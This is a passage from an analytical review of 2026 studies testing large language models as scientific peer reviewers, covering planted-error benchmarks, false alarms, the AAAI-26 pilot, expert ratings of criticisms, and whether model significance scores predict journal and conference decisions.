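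*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. For example, an abstract might report a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gave the original 2.25. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each paper so a careful reader could find the error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. Models caught the first batch so easily that Litvak had to make harder ones, often by deleting information instead of changing it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics.

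Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data, and made four versions of each. One version was clean, and each of the others contained up to four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one of a more general kind. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

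Another approach uses real mistakes instead of artificial ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged or that retraction notices had described. However, the papers may also contain unrecorded errors, and a model gets no credit for finding those. The newest SPOT result, from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), covers 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science.

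The table shows the highest score in each test, except for Alharbi's, which is an average over two models.

| Test | Known errors | System | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS*, November 2025 | 713 planted | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted, eight subject areas | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| SPOT subset, June 2026 | 29 real | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
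| Alharbi, August 2026 | 145 planted | Two open-weight models, told to verify | 22.2% |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics, November 2026 | 177 planted | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning, November 2026 | 180 planted | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81.1% |

### Why the scores differ so much

The scores in these rows aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own errors, and Litvak's first batch shows that a team can easily choose ones that are too simple to find. The teams behind OpenAIReview, Skepthical and the Paper Assistant Tool also tested their own tools. Google's high score is for one checkable kind of error. Google left out problems such as duplicated figures, which make up most of SPOT.

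The choice of model matters most. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, caught 1.1%. This fits You and colleagues' warning that a model trained to imitate reviewers learns to sound like them without checking anything, although a model that small might have failed whatever its training. Alharbi's low figure comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two freely downloadable models that were already old in August 2026. It is weak evidence of what the best systems can do, but a reviewer who pastes a paper into whatever model is at hand may get similarly poor results.

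The instructions also affect how many errors a model catches. Alharbi's two models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues found a larger effect with Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers. It caught 28.8% of the errors with the one-sentence prompt, when it read the astrophysics papers but ran no code, and 61.0% with detailed instructions, when it wrote and ran 21 scripts.

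Even then it never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, caught 47%. So designers have to force an AI reviewer to check something, not just give it the means to.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that the teams behind SPOT and a similar test used prompts written specifically to extract errors. Scores on these tests therefore measure whether a model can find an error when told to look for one, and can overstate how often it would mention one in an ordinary review.

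Pooling several models helps find more errors. Together, all the systems Litvak tried caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone, whereas running the same model three times found no additional errors. Nguyen and colleagues reached 83.3% by pooling six models. This is encouraging for verification, but pooling also combines every model's false alarms.

### False alarms

On the clean copies, Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints to be clearly false. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module judged many more of the stronger systems' complaints about mathematics to be false, 30% for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers. This is a problem for the verify-not-judge position, since one would expect checking to be most clear-cut in mathematics. But the module may have been wrong about some of these complaints, and human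 experts would have to check them.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the number of comments is itself a problem. The best system, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments on ten papers to catch its 71 errors. Some of the other 441 probably describe real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody has checked how many. Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false positives and nitpicks. An area chair with many papers to handle won't sort through fifty comments on each, though an author might do so for their own paper.

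### What the models miss

The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure, which are a reader's main protection against selective reporting. Noticing an omission requires knowing what a good paper would have said. If the sepsis paper had left out how patients came to receive the drug, there would be no false sentence to find, and the flaw would be just as fatal.

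LLMs were also weak at detecting faulty reasoning, at least in 2025. Dycke and Gurevych treated a paper as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings, and they had an LLM break one link at a time in nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing. In one paper, the LLM changed the claim that a system beat "text-only baselines" and earlier methods of its own type to the claim that it beat "all existing models", without adding evidence. They then compared automatic reviews of the original and altered papers by how much they discussed soundness, how positive they were, and what score they gave. The broken logic had no significant effect on these measures for any of the automatic reviewers.

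That is a striking failure, but the test measures the average tone of reviews, not whether they name the flaw. A reviewer could mention an overclaim and still give the same score. Some of the edits were also mild, such as lowering a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion. Newer systems do better on tests that measure whether they notice errors. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can compare a claim with text from ten pages earlier. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, this method caught 68.4% of reasoning errors, compared with 36.8% for a single prompt.

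LLMs can also miss errors that other people have already found. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models classified the article as not retracted, and when they did report a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. This is more a failure of memory than of judgement, and a web search would fix it. But Claude Code did not use its access to cited papers, which suggests that a reviewing tool should require the search.

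Alharbi's models handled figures badly. They caught fewer errors and gave higher scores when they could see the figures than when they had only the text. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI-26 pilot, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested an AI reviewer on real submissions. Asking an LLM for a review in a single step had given poor results, so the organisers divided the work into stages. GPT-5 first examined a paper's story (the gap it claims to fill and whether the evidence supports the claim), then its presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and wrote a final version with no score or recommendation.

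Each review cost less than a dollar. The organisers found no invented references, a well-known fault of LLMs, among 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews. The only mistake was a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

Survey respondents rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored higher than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points, their largest lead), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and making suggestions about research design (0.49). However, respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

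The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because different people rated the two kinds of review. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews, and reviewers and chairs gave 71% of those. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews, and authors whose papers were rejected have reasons to be unhappy with human reviewers.

Reviewers and chairs tended to see the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. Of these respondents, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper. In the 320 usable written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking. One author praised the technical detail but said the review sometimes read like an exhaustive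 checklist that didn't make clear enough which issues affected the paper's contribution.

### Planted flaws in significance

These are opinions, and people who expect a machine to lack judgement may be quick to conclude that it does. The organisers also built a planted-error test called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages. GPT-5.4 planted 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and the organisers compared the full system with a single prompt. Two people then independently checked 35 of the flaws to see whether a reviewer should raise them.

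| Type of planted flaw | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Flaws that both checkers judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

The gap between 76% for correctness and 45% for significance is weaker evidence than it looks that AI can check a paper's claims but not judge its significance, because the gap depends on what counts as a planted significance flaw. According to the appendix to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, GPT-5.4 received the paper's source text and a definition of the flaw type with examples. It returned the original passage, an altered passage and an explanation of why a reviewer should catch the change.

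The appendix prints no sample of a significance flaw, but the system's significance stage looks for related published work and missing comparisons, so a typical one might resemble this invented pair:

- **Original:** "We extend an existing scheduling method to tasks of unequal length."
- **Altered:** "We give the first scheduling method for tasks of unequal length."

A review would get credit only if it identified the false claim to be first and cited specific text as support. That takes knowledge of the literature, and it is closer to checking originality than to judging whether anyone needs to schedule tasks of unequal length. A model could catch every flaw of this kind and still be unable to tell which papers matter.

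The human checkers agreed that only three of the seven significance flaws were worth raising. If that is typical, a sensible reviewer would ignore about half of the planted flaws and be marked down for it. The system did worst on the two types of flaw that the checkers trusted least. Seven flaws are far too few to correct the 45% figure, but they are enough to make comparing it with the 76% unreliable.

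The system also seems to have found some of these flaws and then dropped them. The significance stage alone named 82 of the 154 planted flaws, but the final reviews named only 69. In the other four categories, the final reviews caught at least as many as the specialised stage. Either GPT-5 discarded important points while writing the final reviews, or it rightly left out trivial ones. We can't tell which from the published figures.

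### Do LLMs put serious problems first?

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well reviewers prioritise flaws, comparing five automatic reviewers with human ones on 1,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences. An LLM extracted the flaws that each review raised, discarded invalid ones and sorted the rest into critical flaws, such as a broken proof, and minor ones, such as typos. One system, Reviewer2, named 59% of the critical flaws, compared with 34% for human reviewers. The other four systems named between 22% and 33%.

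Phan and colleagues built the list of flaws that reviewers had to find by merging the valid flaws from human and AI reviews, so it contains no flaw that everybody missed. A reviewer that raises many points also adds to the list and gets credit for finding those flaws. Reviewer2's lead shows that it raises many criticisms that an LLM judge accepts as critical, but not that it would catch 59% of the critical flaws that exist.

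For prioritisation, Phan and colleagues gave each critical flaw a weight $w$ of 2 and each minor flaw a weight of 1, and then discounted flaws that come later in the review:

$$\text{CPS} = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\log_2(p_i + 1)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of flaw $i$. Phan and colleagues divided the total by the highest total possible for the same flaws in any order. People and all five AI systems scored about 0.97 out of 1, and they call the AI systems' prioritisation near-perfect.

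But it is hard to get a low score on this measure. A review that lists two critical flaws and three minor ones scores 0.82 even in the worst possible order, with all the minor flaws first, and a random order scores 0.90 on average. A result of 0.97 is better than chance, but the narrow range of scores makes it hard to tell a good judge of severity from a mediocre one.

Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview's severity labels carry some information. They took pairs of conference papers in which one had done well by measures such as citations or review scores and the other had done badly. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made more "major" comments on the weaker paper in 78% of pairs, counting ties as half. Its "minor" comments were a poor guide to which paper was weaker, as we would expect if the labels reflect severity.

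People and LLMs also differ in what they criticise. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of more than 11,000 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, a model anyone can download. About 45% of the weaknesses people raised concerned a paper's ideas, assumptions, limits or place in its field, compared with 38% of Gemma's. Gemma raised more procedural points but gave more explicit reasons for its criticisms.

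The researchers then told Gemma to concentrate on what expert reviewers care about, including the importance of the problem. On a sample of 600 papers, the share of higher-level criticisms rose only from 38% to 41%. The score for how fully Gemma argued its points rose from 1.77 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with a human average of 1.58. The prompt mostly made Gemma argue the same kinds of points at greater length. An LLM did the labelling, and the test covered only one fairly weak model, so stronger models may respond differently.

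### Forty-five scientists rate the criticisms

The best evidence on whether LLMs raise criticisms that matter comes from the study by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The scientists worked in the physical, biological and health sciences, so unlike most of the evidence, this study isn't about how AI reviews AI papers. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers close to their own specialism. They first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that it was clear and the problem existed. They then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it had any significance, judged whether it was backed by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

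| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were less reliable than the best human about whether a problem existed, but better at raising problems that mattered. A simple version of the view that AI can check claims but not judge significance would predict the opposite.

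Part of the AI reviewers' lead in significance comes from the order of the questions. Raters scored a criticism's significance only if they had first judged it correct, so the AI reviewers' extra mistakes don't lower their averages. If wrong criticisms counted as zero, GPT-5.2 would score about 1.39 (0.862 × 1.61), and the top-rated human, Claude and Gemini would all score about 1.28. Only GPT-5.2 would then be ahead, which matches the last column of the table, where it is the only model with a statistically significant lead over the top-rated human.

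AI reviews were limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues think the limit made the test stricter for the AI reviewers, but it could also have made them look better. A reviewer who may raise only five points will leave out the typos, while a conscientious human will list them and lower their own average. Kim and colleagues analysed the results paper by paper, which stops long reviews from dominating the totals but doesn't remove this effect.

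Their later tests give some idea of its size. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, it made about twice as many, and the share that an AI grader passed as correct, significant and well evidenced barely changed (94% and 95%). But the AI grader may be too generous to settle the matter, since it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on nearly the same set of papers, whereas the scientists had passed 60%. A fairer test would ask the human reviewers for their five most important points too.

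The scientists also often disagreed about significance. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on the three-level significance scale only 59.9% of the time. Random disagreement makes real differences harder to detect, so it can't by itself explain why all three models came out ahead, but a bias the scientists shared could. The AI reviewers had to set out each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, which may have made their points look more significant than a human's two-line remark. The low agreement still means that models have no precise standard of significance to meet. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a rater, agreed with the scientists on 56.7% of significance ratings, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

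The scientists' written comments show where the models misjudged severity. The most common weakness, cited in 54 of 260 negative comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the collaboration keeps them internal and nobody in the field expects to see them in a paper. In another 46 comments, the scientists objected to demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

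In 37 other comments, scientists pointed out that the paper contained what the AI had said was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper corrected for it in an equation and several lines of text. However, the AI reviewers read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct.

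More recent models still miss a lot of what people notice. Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into an automatic test. Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 39% of the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well evidenced. GPT-5.4 raised 27%, or 42% with the higher limit.

### A significant criticism is not a significant paper

These results complicate any plan in which machines check papers and people decide what matters. The scientists thought that the AI reviewer often chose the right problems to report. Its claims that a problem exists most need a second look, and a person can often check them quickly, for example by looking for an equation that is supposedly missing. For individual criticisms, a sensible arrangement might be almost the reverse, with the AI proposing which problems matter and a person verifying that they exist.

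An AI reviewer that can tell which errors matter may still be unable to tell which papers matter. The significance of a criticism depends mostly on how much of the paper's argument rests on the faulty part. The criticism that the doctors chose the patients would weaken a paper on a hiccup cure as much as it weakens the sepsis paper, and a reviewer can work this out without knowing how many people die of sepsis.

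The Nature-family study couldn't have tested the wider judgement anyway. Journal editors had eventually accepted all 82 papers, so reviewers had no pointless paper like the salt-water one to recognise. The rating scale would also have been a poor fit for such a paper, because it measured how much a criticism could help the authors improve their work, and no revision could fix the fact that nobody needs the salt-water paper's numbers.

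## Do LLM ratings of importance match what editors and committees decide?

Researchers test whether a model can judge a paper's importance by comparing its scores with what editors or committees decided. Overall scores from recent models predict acceptance to some extent, but it is much less clear whether their ratings of importance do, because most studies collect only an overall score. The main exception is the study by Lu and colleagues, who conclude that LLMs can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. Their main result is based on 18 published papers.

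### The finance and accounting study

Lu and colleagues took 276 papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research. GPT-4o scored each paper as it stood at the meeting, and the researchers looked up which ones had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. Eighteen had (6.5%). They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each kind of score:

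$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha s_i + \text{controls}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that paper $i$ reaches a top journal and $s_i$ is its score, measured in standard deviations. The controls are the paper's length, the number of authors, their schools, publication records and editorial posts, and which conference it came from. If $\alpha$ is zero, the score does not help predict publication. If it is 0.69, a score one standard deviation higher doubles the odds. The z-value in brackets is $\alpha$ divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±1.96 are statistically significant at the 5% level.

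| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a referee guide | GPT-5 | GPT-4o, 41 accounting papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.691 (2.00) | 0.758 (2.16) | 0.677 (2.31) | 1.506 (2.09) |
| Exposition | 0.667 (2.68) | 0.007 (0.03) | 0.490 (1.71) | 1.271 (1.94) |
| Originality | −0.069 (−0.33) | −0.189 (−0.76) | −0.148 (−0.66) | 0.904 (1.62) |
| Significance | −0.141 (−0.56) | −0.228 (−0.97) | 0.389 (1.33) | −0.237 (−0.37) |
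| Overall | 0.495 (2.39) | 0.203 (0.80) | 0.806 (1.88) | 1.558 (2.23) |

In the first test, papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to reach a top journal. Its scores for correctness and exposition (how clearly the paper is written) also predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The correctness and significance scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so GPT-4o wasn't simply giving the same papers high marks for everything.

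To help the model, Lu and colleagues then gave it the full text of a refereeing guide before each paper. In the guide, Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer tell referees that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. The significance score still predicted nothing. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, five of which had reached a top accounting journal, and again when GPT-5 scored the finance papers.

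The researchers also checked whether the models could have memorized the outcomes. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, before any of the papers appeared in a journal. When asked for each paper's publication status, it answered that it didn't know for 96% of papers given the title alone, and for 90% given the authors too. It sometimes answered that a paper was published, but no more often for papers that really were. GPT-5's training data run to September 2024, after some of the papers were published, and it named the right journal for four. The researchers dropped two of these, which had been submitted or online before that date. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

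### What 18 published papers can show

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect. GPT-5's significance coefficient is 0.389 with a z-value of 1.33, so its standard error is about 0.29 and its approximate 95% interval is

$$0.389 \pm 1.96 \times 0.29 \approx (-0.18,\ 0.96)$$

A one-standard-deviation rise in GPT-5's significance score could do anything from lowering the odds of publication by a sixth to multiplying them by 2.6. The data can't establish Lu and colleagues' claim that GPT-5 is no more informative than GPT-4o about whether a paper matters. They also can't show that GPT-5 judges correctness better than significance, because its correctness coefficient, 0.677, is well inside the interval for its significance coefficient.

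The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger. Its significance coefficient has an interval of about −0.63 to 0.35, which excludes an effect as large as the one for correctness. But the correctness coefficient is also uncertain, with an interval that starts just above zero. If the two estimates are independent, which is a reasonable assumption when the scores are nearly uncorrelated, the difference between them has a z-value of about 1.9. This suggests a real difference but falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

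With so few published papers, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If GPT-4o's significance score predicted publication half as strongly as its correctness score seemed to, a study of this size, with a standard error of about 0.25, would find a statistically significant result less than a third of the time. The accounting test is weaker still, since its regressions use seven predictors to explain five publications. Lu and colleagues advise reading that table for its pattern rather than its magnitudes, but the pattern is also uncertain because it depends on small differences in z. They count exposition (z = 1.94) as a predictor at the 10% level, but not originality (z = 1.62).

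GPT-4o's exposition coefficient fell from 0.667 to 0.007 when it was given the referee guide, although the papers and the model were the same. The coefficients are probably noisy, or adding a long document changes the scores in ways that have little to do with its advice. Either explanation is more likely than the guide making the model unable to recognise clear writing. The guide's failure to improve the significance score is therefore weak evidence that the model can't judge significance. The guide also doesn't cover which questions in finance are currently open, which a referee needs to know to judge importance.

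The choice of models also limits the test. GPT-4o had only a three-sentence prompt and could not search the literature. GPT-5 is newer, but Lu and colleagues ran it at minimal reasoning effort, the setting at which it reasons least before answering. Both models were well behind the best available when the study appeared in October 2026.

### What publication within two years measures

The programme committees had already chosen these papers, presumably in part because they seemed important, and would have rejected the salt-water paper. This selection narrows the range of importance in the sample and so weakens any correlation, as it may have done among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. GPT-4o might therefore be able to tell an important finance paper from a trivial one and still fail this test.

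The two-year limit may also favour correctness and exposition. After two years, 249 of the 276 papers had not appeared in any journal, and Lu and colleagues cite evidence that many conference papers take more than five years to be accepted. So the study partly measures how fast a paper gets through review. A clear, well-executed draft needs fewer rounds of revision, while an ambitious but less polished paper may need several. Lu and colleagues say the short window biases their estimates towards zero. That would be its only effect if delays were random, but if delays depend on polish, the window could also create some of the difference between the estimates for correctness and significance.

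The study found that papers with higher correctness scores were more likely to be published, but nobody checked whether the papers were correct, so this doesn't show that the model found errors. If Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer are right that most submissions are correct, an accurate measure of correctness should not predict acceptance very well. Their account may understate how often editors reject papers over methods, or GPT-4o's correctness score may partly measure how finished a draft looks, which would fit its correlation of 0.41 with the exposition score.

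The study shows that GPT-4o's significance scores, from a short prompt, did little to predict which already selected finance papers would soon reach a top journal. The broader claim that LLMs can't tell whether research matters needs evidence from more papers, better models and other measures of importance.

### Other tests of separate scores

Few other studies can test the split. Those that use the REF's scale, for example, usually ask ChatGPT for a single quality score. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), in most fields such scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini track departments' average results better than long-term citation rates do. That would be surprising if the models couldn't judge significance, but rigour alone might produce the correlation.

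In an appendix to *Paper Circle* (2026), several freely downloadable models predicted the separate scores that human reviewers had given ICLR submissions for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall rating. Correlations with the human scores were weak across the models, generally below 0.25. The models were apparently poor at ranking papers on any of these scores, and did not do clearly better on soundness. This doesn't fit the idea that LLMs judge correctness well and only significance badly, although stronger models might show this difference.

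### Posters and talks at ICLR 2026

ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters and picks a few for talks, known as orals. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) collected 13,718 submissions to the 2026 conference, of which 224 became orals. If committees choose talks partly for importance, a model that can judge importance should rate orals above posters.

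Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez selected 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers, matched by topic, and removed any sign of the decision from the files. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every paper without web access and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral | p-value, poster against oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.38 |
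| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Average of human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 0.000000003 |

All three models' ratings clearly separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but none separated papers accepted as posters from those accepted as oral presentations, which human ratings did easily. This appears to support the view that AI can check a paper's claims but not judge its significance, since the models seem to identify competent papers but not exceptional ones.

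However, the comparison favours the human reviewers. The human figure for each paper is an average of several ratings, which cancels some of the noise and allows values such as 5.33. Each model gave one rating on a coarse scale and never used 0 or 10, which left few scores for separating one good paper from another. The sample may also be smaller than stated, because the published test statistics for accepted and rejected papers fit about 50 papers per category, not 100. With only 50 per category, the study could miss a moderate difference between posters and orals.

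Committees see the human ratings when they choose the talks, so those ratings helped decide which papers became orals. It is therefore unsurprising that they predict orals. The models' ratings had no part in the decisions. The same circularity affects two other results. Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 acceptance better than AI scores did. Phan and colleagues found that human reviews scored higher for novelty when the paper was later accepted, while reviews from five automated systems showed no such difference.

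It would be fairer to compare the models with a human whose opinion the committee never saw. That person might not do very well, given how little the two NeurIPS committees agreed on which papers to highlight. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez say their result shows a mismatch with the conference's decisions and is not definitive evidence that LLMs can't recognise excellent science.

### Evidence that models can pick out the best papers

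*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports a more favourable result for papers from the same conference. It tested a reviewing tool called AIPR on 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals, with hypotheses fixed in advance. AIPR scores each paper out of 100, and ratings for novelty and applicability make up about 70% of the total. Using the small model GPT-5.4-mini, it scored a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of 100 papers, the figure was 87% with the full GPT-5.4, and 80% when that model was given only a one-paragraph prompt. Georgantas lists an AIPR address, so an independent replication would be welcome.

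The share of orals rose from 3% in the lowest band of scores to 33% in the highest. But only accepted papers can be orals, so most of that rise could come from the scores separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Going by the published percentages, 28 of the 69 accepted papers in the top band were orals (41%), compared with 22 of the 81 in the lower four bands (27%). This hints that the scores separated orals from posters, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Georgantas doesn't claim that the tool can rank strong papers.

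Special training also seems to help. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models on thousands of machine-learning papers to predict acceptance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without such training, could reliably pick out only the papers that reviewers had rated lowest, while the trained models were also accurate on the highest-rated papers. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, trained a small model to predict which of two papers reviewers had preferred and combined its predictions into a ranking. Their system scored 0.71 on ICLR 2025 papers on a standard measure of how well a ranking fills its top 20 places, compared with 0.46 for the next best system.

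So papers contain information about which ones committees will favour, and a model can learn to use it, but that information may not be about importance. Konan and colleagues' best model used images of the pages and outperformed versions given only the text. This suggests that figures and layout help predict committees' choices, though figures present results as well as showing polish.

Konan and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy any judge could reach. They assumed that each paper has a chance of acceptance that depends on its content, and that the committee's decision is partly luck. They then chose a spread of chances that reproduces how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed in 2021. Under these assumptions, even a judge who knew every paper's exact chance would correctly predict only about 80% of decisions in a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.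 Their best model correctly predicted 68% of decisions at ICLR, and the best general-purpose model about 65%. Both did little better than guessing on papers with middling ratings, where an editor would most want help.

### Tests of the latest models before the decisions

The most recent test, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), avoids the circularity by comparing models with reviewers instead of with decisions. Twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, while the conference was still considering them. Each model filled in the official form, with a rating from 1 to 4, and then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions.

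For each paper, Guo set one human reviewer aside and used the average of the other two as the standard. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated with that standard at 0.44, compared with 0.23 for the reviewer set aside. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the human. The uncertainty is large enough that the models may be no better than a human reviewer, but they are probably not much worse. Matching a human reviewer is also a low bar, because ICLR reviewers barely agree with one another.

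*Style over Substance?* (2026) used a similar design on 504 papers from ICLR 2026 and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the remaining reviewers' average than a human reviewer's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse than the human. But this comparison measures how close the scores are, so a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score would do well without distinguishing between papers. Guo's correlations don't have this problem.

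Ratings were much less informative than percentiles. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Guo also tested some of the models on 40 ICLR 2026 papers whose acceptance decisions were already known. GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while its percentiles did so 72% of the time. The percentiles evidently reflected differences in quality that the four-point rating scale was too coarse to show. This is another reason for caution about the oral-versus-poster study, which used only ratings.

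The models did worse on exceptional papers. Guo gave them papers that had won awards at leading conferences in 2025 and 2026 and left out any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra recommended rejecting 18 of the remaining 20, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 7 of 12. Percentiles rescued only some of the models:

| Median percentile | Ordinary submissions | Award-winning papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 59 |
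| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 51 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 | 77 |

This is probably the best current evidence that strong models can miss papers that experts consider outstanding, but it isn't conclusive. The samples are small, and leaving out recognised papers removes some of the most famous winners. Award committees also disagree and make mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon placed the award papers clearly higher, so not all LLMs share this failure.

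Leaving out recognised papers was necessary because newer models remember many papers. From the title alone, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on, and it correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised while reviewing them, although about five acceptances would have been expected. It also claimed to recognise new submissions that first appeared online months after its own release. Those claims can't come from memory of the papers, and may just mean that something about a paper seemed familiar.

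### The same paper under a different model

An editor who relied on ratings would also get very different decisions from different versions of the same model. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, recommended accepting 10%. Telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not eliminate this difference. The two versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers.

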